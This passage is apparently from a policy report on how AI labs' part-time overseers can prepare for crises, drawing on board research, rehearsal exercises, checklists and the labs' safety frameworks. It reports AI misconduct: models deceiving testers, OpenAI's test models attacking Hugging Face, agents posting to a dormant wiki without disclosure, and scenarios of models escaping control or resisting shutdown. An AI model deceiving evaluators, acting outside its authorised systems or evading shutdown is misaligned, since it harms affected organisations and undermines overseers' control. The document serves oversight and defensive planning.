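The bodies that oversee AI developers are smaller than the boards Forbes and Milliken had in mind, which makes it easier for members to get to know one another. A board of ten contains 45 pairs of members, compared with ten pairs on OpenAI's five-member committee and six on Anthropic's four-member trust. If members shared a two-hour meeting equally, each trustee could speak for 30 minutes and each member of a ten-person board for 12, less any time for the managers' presentation.

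### Years together and hours available

Research on real boards mostly uses length of service as a rough guide to how much directors have worked together. In *Zombie Board*, Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary (2018) found that companies' value and performance rose and then fell as directors' average service lengthened. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay decisions followed the same pattern. Huang and Hilary think directors learn on the job for some years, after which entrenchment outweighs what they learn. Katz and Allen saw a similar rise and decline in engineering groups.

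Ni Li and Aida Sijamic Wahid's *Director Tenure Diversity and Board Monitoring Effectiveness* (2018) found that boards whose members had served for widely different lengths of time made the chief executive's job depend more on performance. Audit committees with such a mix also had fewer accounting errors to correct. This is some evidence from boards themselves in favor of overlapping terms, though well-run companies may be better at replacing directors gradually.

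None of this research measured how boards performed in an emergency. Profit, pay and dismissals accumulate over years, and a board could do well on all three and still mishandle a crisis that lasts a weekend. But these outcomes do at least result from deliberation, so they are closer to an overseer's work than how long an operation takes.

Directors' lack of time may be a bigger problem than their unfamiliarity with one another. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors in the late 2010s found that directors of American public companies worked roughly 250 hours a year, including preparation and travel, or about five hours a week. At that pace, a director would work about two hours in the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting a critical safety incident. To be useful in a lab crisis, she would have to drop her other commitments almost at once.

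*Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), by Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, defined a board as busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable, and their boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor performance. Weak companies might attract busy directors, which would produce the same pattern.

*Distracted Directors*, by Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014), uses the sudden deaths of directors to deal with this problem. When a director dies, the surviving members of that board have more work there and less time for their other boards. Investors marked down the shares of those other companies, although nothing had happened at them. This suggests that directors' attention is valuable and that an emergency elsewhere can divert it.

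But Laura Casares Field, Michelle Lowry and Anahit Mkrtchyan found in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013) that busy boards added value at companies that had recently listed their shares, probably because such companies need advice more than supervision. Anthropic is now such a company, so directors who run or have run other large companies may be helping it with advice. They could still be poorly placed to respond to a sudden crisis on a weekend.

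Knowing each other also helps directors less when they are busy. Two directors who know each other well can't work together while one of them is in a day-long meeting at another company. A committee could therefore gain more from knowing who is free this week than from another year of serving together.

### Scientists advising on a new disease

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is one of the closest comparisons to an oversight body in a highly uncertain crisis. The government assembles it afresh for each emergency, and many of its participants are academics who keep their university posts. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

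SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020, and by 13 March, just over seven weeks later, participants who attended every time had shared 15 meetings. Christopher Stubbs has been on Anthropic's trust for about as long and has shared at most six meetings with the other trustees. A part-time group can evidently build up shared experience quickly once an emergency begins, but by then it is already making decisions.

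Many participants also already knew one another from standing groups on respiratory viruses and epidemic modelling, which may have had drawbacks as well as benefits. The official inquiry into the UK's handling of Covid-19, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one of influenza. It also criticised groupthink among the government's advisers in the years before Covid-19. Experts who had planned together for influenza may have shared assumptions that fitted the new disease badly, much as the esports players kept routines from the old game.

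On 13 March, SAGE concluded that it had underestimated the number of UK cases because the data behind its models arrived five to seven days late. Three days later it advised the government to add social distancing measures as soon as possible. The prime minister announced a national lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, cites modelling that suggests locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

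The inquiry found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government made this advice less effective by not stating its aims clearly. It also recommended recruiting experts openly, so that a wider range of people could take part.

These findings fit the view that power and information matter more than how well members know each other. Late data misled people who were meeting twice a week, and knowing each other better would not have made the data arrive sooner. Unclear goals would be just as damaging in a lab crisis. A committee that asks whether a model is "safe enough" may get a careful but useless answer if it hasn't agreed whether it is trying to prevent a small chance of catastrophe or to keep ordinary harm below some level.

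SAGE could only advise ministers, who made the decisions and could blame the science or ignore it, so it never had to enforce a decision. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which gives its members more reason to hesitate and the company more reason to pressure them. SAGE was also much larger than any of these bodies, could call on specialist subgroups, and worked on the same emergency for two years. Its experience is a better guide to how part-time experts reason about something new than to whether they can stand up to those they oversee.

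### Which lab crises resemble known emergencies

Whether a crisis is unfamiliar depends on who is handling it. Post and colleagues give the example of a utility company's crisis team, which would know more about gas leaks than about a large-scale infrastructure failure. Similarly, a lab's engineers may have seen a dozen models escape a test environment, while its trustees have never seen one. The table takes the point of view of part-time overseers with no background in AI safety.

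| Lab crisis | What overseers can take from known emergencies | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals break into the company's systems | Established methods for containing a breach and notifying victims | Little, unless the intruders copy a model's weights |
| A model crosses a danger threshold that the company set in advance | Product delays and recalls, and the company's own rules | Whether untried safeguards will work |
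| A model deceives the people testing it | The release can wait, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra | What the deception means, and whether any later test is reliable |
| A model attacks another organisation | Containing the attack, preserving evidence and telling the victim | Why the model did it, and whether similar tests are safe |
| The board loses trust in the chief executive | Many boards have replaced a chief executive | Whether nearly all the staff will threaten to leave for another company |

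The findings about crews probably apply best to criminal break-ins and threats to the chief executive's position, which have the most precedents. In these crises, a body whose members know one another should have an advantage if it also has the authority to act. Even a staff revolt is more predictable after the events of 2023 at OpenAI, and any board can now plan for one.

Deceptive models and unauthorised attacks have fewer precedents, but parts of each are familiar. Telling Hugging Face that OpenAI's models had attacked it required no new theory of AI, and an ordinary incident procedure should have made that happen sooner. Deciding whether to resume the tests did require judgment about something new. Overseers could let a practised group of engineers and lawyers follow its routine for the notification, while they take longer to decide about the tests.

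Losing control of a model that can copy itself or resist shutdown would have almost no useful precedent. Shared routines would help least in such a crisis, as would a list of roles drawn up for a different emergency. Members would depend on finding people who understand the evidence and on hearing rival explanations of it, so knowing whom to ask would still help.

A crisis can also change from one kind to another. The attack on Hugging Face could have looked like an ordinary break-in until the intruder turned out to be a model under test. Overseers would have to notice such a change while dealing with the original problem. Post and colleagues warn that people tend to believe a situation is more familiar than it is.

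## What rehearsals achieve

A committee can practise noticing such a change by rehearsing its response to an invented emergency. The organiser can script an apparent criminal break-in that turns out, an hour later, to be the work of the company's own model.

### What near-strangers could gain

Rehearsing together makes members more familiar with one another. Familiarity is usually measured by the average number of tasks that each pair of members has done together, and by that measure the gain is small. Three rehearsals would raise the estimated average on Anthropic's trust from 23 to 26. This probably understates the benefit, because a six-hour simulation counts the same as a routine meeting.

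Trustees who rehearse together also learn who can do what. A new trustee might discover that one colleague is good at questioning test results, and that nobody on the trust knows employment law. In the experiments on transactive memory, training together worked better than training separately, so four trustees who each took a course on AI incidents would probably gain less than four who rehearsed an incident together.

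Rehearsals can also expose faults in a plan, such as a call list that still includes an engineer who left in the spring. Long-time colleagues need this check as much as near-strangers do, because their familiarity with one another doesn't keep the list up to date.

### Tabletop exercises and full simulations

In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. A facilitator describes the situation, answers questions, and moves the story on once the group has finished discussing it. In a full simulation, participants work under time pressure, have to phone the people they would phone in a real emergency, and get information late or in pieces.

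The difference matters most when a decision depends on other people. A committee in a tabletop exercise can suspend a test by saying so, whereas in a simulation someone has to find the engineer who can suspend it, late at night, and convince her that the order is genuine. A simulation can also include a chief executive, played by an outsider, who leaves something important out of his briefing, but it costs far more to organise and takes the company's staff away from other work.

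### How much training helps teams

Teams that train together usually improve. *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues, 2008) combined results from 2,650 teams and found that training accounted for roughly 12% to 19% of the variation in outcomes. *The Effects of Team Training on Team Outcomes* (Delise, Gorman and colleagues, 2010) combined 41 results from 23 studies and found an average improvement of 0.85 standard deviations. That is equivalent to about 15% of the variation, so the two reviews agree closely.

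The last column of the table converts each average that Delise and colleagues found into the share of untrained teams that a typical trained team would beat, assuming performance follows a bell curve.

| Results included | Improvement (standard deviations) | Untrained teams beaten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 80% |
| Newly formed teams | 0.92 | 82% |
| Established teams | 0.62 | 73% |
| Measured straight after training | 0.91 | 82% |
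| Measured later, in an applied setting | 0.68 | 75% |

Newly formed teams gained at least as much as established ones, which is encouraging for near-strangers but not conclusive. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 11 of the 41 results came from established teams. Researchers had formed many of the new teams for a laboratory task, where improvement may be easier than on a real committee. Salas and colleagues also concluded that the stability of a team's membership affects how much it gains.

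The effects also varied widely. Delise and colleagues give an interval around their overall average that runs from just below zero to 1.74, so some kinds of training, possibly including lectures, may achieve almost nothing. In *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017) combined results from 72 interventions and found clear gains overall, but no clear effect on teamwork from lectures alone. A committee probably won't learn to use the company's emergency plan just by hearing a presentation about it.

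It is less clear how long the gains last. Teams in applied settings might have improved less because they forgot what they learned, because real work is harder than a training exercise, or by chance. Research on individuals suggests that forgetting is a serious problem. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people had when their training ended. Mental skills faded more than physical ones, which is a concern for a committee that rehearses once a year.

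### Why tabletop exercises are harder to judge

Little of this evidence comes from tabletop exercises. The studies behind these averages compared trained teams with untrained ones, or with their own earlier performance, on tasks that researchers could score. A tabletop exercise usually happens once, with no comparison group and no correct answer. The organisers take notes, ask participants what they thought, and write a report. The emergency they rehearsed for may never come, and if it does, nobody knows how the same people would have handled it without the exercise.

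A report listing the faults an exercise found in a plan is poor evidence that the participants will perform better, because that depends on whether they remember what they learned and whether anyone repairs the faults. Two large American exercises are unusually informative about this because a similar disaster followed each within 14 months.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies spent a week working out what would happen if a slow Category 3 hurricane hit New Orleans. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes the exercise. State planners had asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000. When it came, they had only six weeks to prepare, so they reversed the usual order and held the exercise first, then based the plan on it. To save money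 they also dropped six of the 14 topics they had proposed, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies had already covered.

The scenario predicted flooding throughout the city, 67,000 deaths, and 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after the storm. Within two weeks of the exercise, a contractor had turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft plan. But the plan was vague on some of the most important points. It assigned the transport of rescued people to a federal support function, for example, but did not specify whether state or federal agencies would supply the vehicles.

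The planners knew about this gap. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, they judged that they had done less than 10% of the planning for buses and passengers. A New Orleans official told them the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The planners drew up a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, but no level of government arranged the buses or drivers. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

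Parts of the plan did help. Search-and-rescue crews took people to high ground, and took some of them on to medical staging areas that participants had designed in the workshops. FEMA officials consulted the draft constantly, and some of the contractor's planners joined the response to remind people what they had agreed. But crews left many of the people they rescued on dry ground for days without food or water because there were no vehicles to move them.

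A lack of money delayed the fixes. FEMA postponed a workshop planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by the time Katrina hit. The Senate's investigators thought Louisiana should have paid. The House Select Committee on Katrina concluded that officials had only partly applied the lessons of the exercise.

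The planners could identify a shortage of drivers but could not order anyone to hire more. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can require changes to safety procedures, so if a rehearsal showed that nobody could suspend a test at night, the committee could tell the company to fix that. Anthropic's trust would have to work through the directors it elects.

### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

Crimson Contagion, a 2019 rehearsal for a pandemic, included both kinds of exercise. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held tabletop exercises in January and April, a seminar in May and a four-day simulation from 13 to 16 August. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part in the simulation, and more than 35 emergency operations centres opened for it. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of influenza from China to the rest of the world.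 Forecasters in the exercise expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a muddled response in which HHS was supposed to lead but had no way to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. HHS and FEMA tracked events on separate computer systems and sent separate briefings to the White House, causing confusion about whose were official. States did not know whom to ask for supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines for a severe pandemic, and HHS estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion.

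Faults such as duplicate briefings become obvious when two briefings arrive, but they are easy to miss when people only talk through a plan, because each agency can correctly say that it will keep the White House informed.

HHS's head of preparedness signed the findings on 9 December 2019. American health officials learned of the Covid-19 outbreak three weeks later, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

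Some of this criticism is unfair, because nobody could have built a domestic mask industry between August and December. But a few meetings could have settled which department would brief the White House. A committee could likewise sort the faults it finds by how hard they are to fix, and fix the easy ones within weeks, before members forget why they mattered.

The exercise may still have helped the people who took part. Government Technology reported in March 2020 that dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department had participated, and that many of them were now leading the state's response to Covid-19. They had rehearsed a pandemic together seven months earlier. Comparing the 12 participating states with the other 38 could help test whether this made a difference, though the states that joined may have been better prepared anyway.

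The real disease was not influenza, as the exercise had imagined, so what participants learned about stockpiled influenza vaccines was of little use. But the problems with roles, money and supplies did not depend on the virus. Overseers can likewise learn from a scenario that never happens, as long as it makes them use the contacts and procedures they would need in any emergency.

### AI exercises since 2024

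Governments and research institutes have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly with officials and policy analysts. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first such exercise with private companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through an attack on a system that used AI. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

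The exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company after an incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. CISA later held a second exercise and said it would use the lessons from both in a written guide to cooperation, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. It published the guide in January 2025, so a rehearsal led to a written procedure within months.

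Later exercises dealt with stranger events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times in spring 2025 with different groups. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and they did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

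In the first half, participants favoured confronting China if it had attacked, but if an AI agent had escaped, they would need China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. An oversight body could prepare a list of such steps for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

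RAND Europe, with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

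The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Part-time overseers could face all three problems, and the last resembles the position of a director who has publicly defended a chief executive.

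The exercise closest to a lab crisis took place in Washington in April 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of a model. One said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such an event and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. But participants played American government agencies and foreign powers, so the exercise could not show how the developer's own overseers would respond.

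These reports mostly record what participants wished they had, such as agreed thresholds or better technical advice. None of the exercises tested whether these would have led to better decisions. Many participants would also have no part in a real decision. RAND counted only 17 current or former government officials among the 50 people in its four sessions, and the rest were analysts. The analysts' ideas may be just as good, but officials who weren't there got no practice and didn't meet the other participants. For the same reason, committee members should attend rehearsals themselves instead of sending an assistant.

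### Rehearsals by the labs and their overseers

AI developers have promised to rehearse. In its first framework for managing catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) put its Preparedness team in charge of "safety drills" and recommended holding them at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as a theft of model weights. Both companies have since revised these documents. It is unclear how many drills either has held, or whether any directors took part.

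OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's summary of press coverage, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The drills may continue under another team, but the safety committee has good reason to ask who now runs them.

There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust has ever rehearsed a crisis. They may have done so privately, since none of them publishes its agendas and a company would not want to reveal the weaknesses it found. OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* says that company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. These briefings teach members about a model, but don't give them practice at reaching one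 another on a Saturday night or deciding what to do when the company's account is incomplete.

### What a programme would cost a member

A useful programme could take about 18 hours a year. RAND's exercises lasted two hours and required no preparation. The estimate below adds an hour to each tabletop exercise for a debrief, in which members discuss what went well and what they would change. Debriefs seem to be worth the time. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average.

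| Activity | Times a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced call to see who answers | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Tabletop exercise and debrief | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Full simulation with company staff, and debrief | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading before each of the three exercises | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Meeting to check that the company has repaired the faults | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **18** |

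Eighteen hours is about 7% of the 250 hours that a typical American company director works in a year. It would add about 18% to the workload of a trustee who spends two hours a week in meetings. Dropping the simulation would cut the total to 11 hours, but the committee would then have little idea whether its decisions reach the engineers who must carry them out. Cutting the meetings that check repairs would be the worst way to save time, as the Hurricane Pam exercise showed.

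Delise and colleagues found no significant difference between short and long training, which gives some reason to prefer several brief exercises to one long retreat. Holding one every four months would also limit forgetting. The committee could hold the next exercise early whenever somebody joins, so that a newcomer like Christopher Stubbs rehearses within weeks.

The organisers would need far more time than the members, perhaps several weeks for a full simulation. Managers could write the scenario most easily because they know the company's systems, but they have little reason to write one in which managers mislead the committee. An outside evaluator or the committee's own staff could write it instead. Members would also need to hold some rehearsals without the company's managers, to discuss what they would do if they lost confidence in the chief executive.

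## What agreed protocols achieve

A rehearsal shows committee members where they would hesitate. They can settle some of those points beforehand in a *protocol*, a written agreement on who is told of a crisis, who decides, by when and on what evidence. Near-strangers probably gain the most, because a protocol gives newcomers some of the knowledge that long-serving members have built up, such as whom to phone at night.

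### What a protocol settles

The table shows what the invented five-member committee might agree with its company about a model that acts outside the systems it may use.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers a call? | Any confirmed action by a model outside its authorised systems |
| Who must be told? | All five members within an hour, and anyone outside the company who is affected within six |
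| Who decides if members are unreachable? | Any three members; if fewer than three answer within two hours, the chair or a deputy can order a pause but can't lift one |
| What evidence is required? | None beyond the trigger for a pause; to lift it, the full logs, the engineers' own account and an outside adviser's view of both |
| What happens if the committee reaches no decision? | Similar tests stay suspended |
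| Who speaks in public? | The chair for the committee, and one named executive for the company |
| Which lawyers and advisers are ready? | One law firm and one technical evaluator, with confidentiality agreements already signed |

The trigger for calling the committee should be something a tired engineer can recognise. If the rule is to call about any "serious safety concern", someone has to decide whether the concern is serious, and at midnight that may be a manager who doesn't want to delay a launch. But a committee that gets a call about every minor incident will soon stop answering, so its members would have to adjust the trigger after a few months of use.

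The default matters most when members are divided or out of reach. If a test continues until the committee stops it, a manager who wants it to continue only has to delay the meeting. Suspending the test until the committee votes gives the manager a reason to convene the members and answer their questions.

A pause is a sensible default for an internal test, which no customer depends on. It is harder to justify for a model that hospitals and banks use every day, so the committee might prefer a smaller step. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a proposed incident-response framework for frontier models, describes a range of steps, from restricting particular users or uses to shutting a model down. It recommends that developers and their customers agree in advance that the developer may take these steps.

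A committee can take days to arrange lawyers and technical advisers, because a law firm has to check for conflicts of interest, an evaluator has to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company has to give both access to its records. The committee can complete these steps before a crisis.

### Checklists for surgical emergencies

The best evidence that written instructions help people in an emergency comes from surgery. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) studied emergencies that are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one doctor or nurse, much as a lab crisis is rare for any one overseer. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises (HealthDay), including severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest (NEJM Clinician). Each team used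 checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the rest.

Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had a checklist. After adjusting for the hospital, the type of crisis, practice and fatigue, the researchers estimated that checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want their own surgical team to use one.

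Each team worked both with and without checklists, so the result can't be due to better teams choosing to use them. Other simulations had similar results, including two described in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*. On a surgical ward, a written aid reduced missed critical steps from 33% to 10%. In intensive care, checklists raised the number of key items staff completed from seven to nine. The paper also explains that most of this evidence comes from simulators because real emergencies are infrequent and hard to predict.

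The researchers could count the right steps because doctors already knew what they were. A committee also has some steps that are known to be right, such as preserving the logs and warning the victim, and a checklist should help with those. No comparable list exists for working out why a model deceived its testers. The trial also did not compare strangers with old colleagues, so it can't show that a checklist makes up for unfamiliarity.

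People also have to follow the instructions. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes that surgical teams vary in how closely they follow best practice in a crisis, often because skills and knowledge fade. Overseers would forget a protocol too, so they should use it in every rehearsal.

### How fire services fit strangers into one structure

Responders can use a checklist to see what to do and the *incident command system* to see who does it. American fire services developed the system in the 1970s for large fires that brought together crews from many agencies. Every response has the same five parts: command, operations, planning, logistics, and administration and finance. An engine crew from another county can therefore arrive at a fire, report to the right person and start work without knowing anybody there.

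In *The Incident Command System*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied how one fire department used this system to handle fast-changing emergencies. They found that, for all its ranks and rules, the system was more flexible than it looked. The first officer to arrive takes command and fills only the positions the fire requires, then adds others if it grows. Firefighters switch roles when the work changes and may improvise within limits. Someone with the right expertise can take charge of a problem without outranking the others. If a plan fails, commanders can withdraw and reorganise the response from the start.

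An oversight body could adopt much of this. In a crisis over a deceptive model, Paul Christiano could lead the questioning for OpenAI's committee within weeks of joining, even though Zico Kolter is the chair. If a foreign intelligence service turned out to be the cause, a colleague with a security background could take over. Members would need to agree beforehand that such a handover is normal, or the chair might see it as a challenge.

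The evidence for incident command is weaker than for checklists. Bigley and Roberts built a theory from a single department and had no comparison group. *Emergency incident management*, a later study, still treated it as an open question whether such systems help or hinder flexibility in unpredictable incidents. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the system's use in nine disasters and concluded that it works best when its users already form a community and find the demands routine. Firefighters usually meet both conditions, while a central banker and an astrophysicist on the same trust meet neither. Training with the company's engineers would bring the trustees closer to meeting them.

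### Emergencies that fit no category

A protocol covers the cases its drafters foresaw. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

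OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. An engineer who checked the event against those categories could have concluded in good faith that it didn't need to be reported to anyone.

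Misclassifying an emergency can do more harm than failing to classify it. Suppose a company's protocol for stolen data requires secrecy while investigators trace the thief. If the company's own model took the data, that secrecy stops other potential victims from protecting themselves. Firefighting teams with very rigid procedures were less sensitive to changes in their situation, and the same could happen to a committee with a detailed plan.

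Two additions would reduce this risk. Any member or safety researcher could have the right to call the committee about something that fits no category. Members could also stop at fixed times, perhaps every 12 hours, to ask whether they are still following the right plan, though this would help only if they recognised when they weren't.

Anthropic has moved away from detailed lists for a similar reason. It used to specify the controls that more capable future models would need, but found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make about the risks. An argument can cover a danger nobody foresaw, but someone has to judge whether it is good enough, possibly in a hurry and with a launch at stake.

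### OpenAI's rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

This trigger appears to have worked in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its work for two weeks, its first pause over safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the pause covered OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.

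This is the best example of a written rule changing what a developer did, and OpenAI acted without waiting for conclusive evidence. However, the Hugging Face breach a month earlier had also made stronger safeguards more urgent. It is unclear what part, if any, the Safety and Security Committee played.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was also uncertain who would apply it, because OpenAI disputes reports that it disbanded its Preparedness team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee whose protocol names a team or an official has to check after every reorganisation that someone is still responsible and reachable.

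OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident-response plan for how staff judge an incident's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams", investigate and report to regulators. The public description doesn't identify those teams or set an internal deadline. It gives the safety committee oversight of material changes to the framework, but includes no step for informing the committee of an incident. The full plan may include one, but OpenAI has published only this description.

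Under the framework's rule of evidence, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. A committee could use the same rule to decide whether to keep a test suspended.

OpenAI set firmer deadlines for telling the public about incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag suspected model misbehaviour for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as complex, so the victims of the most serious incidents can't rely on the shorter deadlines. An employee who wants to disclose an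 incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, though this helps little if senior leaders are the ones who object.

Stopping a model can be much faster than telling anybody about it. In November OpenAI described a system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This default works even when no overseer is available. To use the stop that requires an instruction, a committee needs to know who may give it and whether the committee's own order would count.

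Agreed protocols may make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If this became a firm rule, a run would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing. OpenAI was still turning its guidelines into a framework.

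### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is clearer about who decides. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers of Anthropic's models, they "promptly" send their decision to the board and the trust. Overseers therefore normally learn of decisions after they are made, although Anthropic also promises the trust regular briefings. The policy has no rule for cases where the two officials disagree or one is unreachable.

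The exception is the relative-risk argument, which needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust, so silence from either body should block the decision. This gives managers a reason to find a missing trustee, but the policy sets no deadline for the overseers and doesn't cover what happens to a model already in use while they deliberate.

Anthropic's commitments to delay a model depend largely on its competitors. It will delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Overseers could hardly establish within 72 hours what every competitor is doing, so the decision would probably depend on judgment.

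Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board receives a summary every quarter, and Anthropic must notify the board promptly if the company itself concludes that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to notify the trust as well.

The most precise deadlines suit public accountability better than emergencies. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. New York allows three days for reporting a critical safety incident. The trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is also too slow for an emergency. The trustees could get advice sooner by approving a reviewer in advance and arranging with the company for that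 reviewer to give a quick preliminary opinion.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, so overseers should know about them. But a trustee who learned the rules in the spring could easily rely on an old version in the autumn.

### Google DeepMind and the EU code

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* says that before general release, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The default is therefore not to release, but several groups could count as that body. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and criticises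 the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

The EU code has the clearest deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and that reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. As with the American laws, a company could meet every deadline before its own safety committee had heard about the incident.

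| | Who decides | Deadline | Default | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
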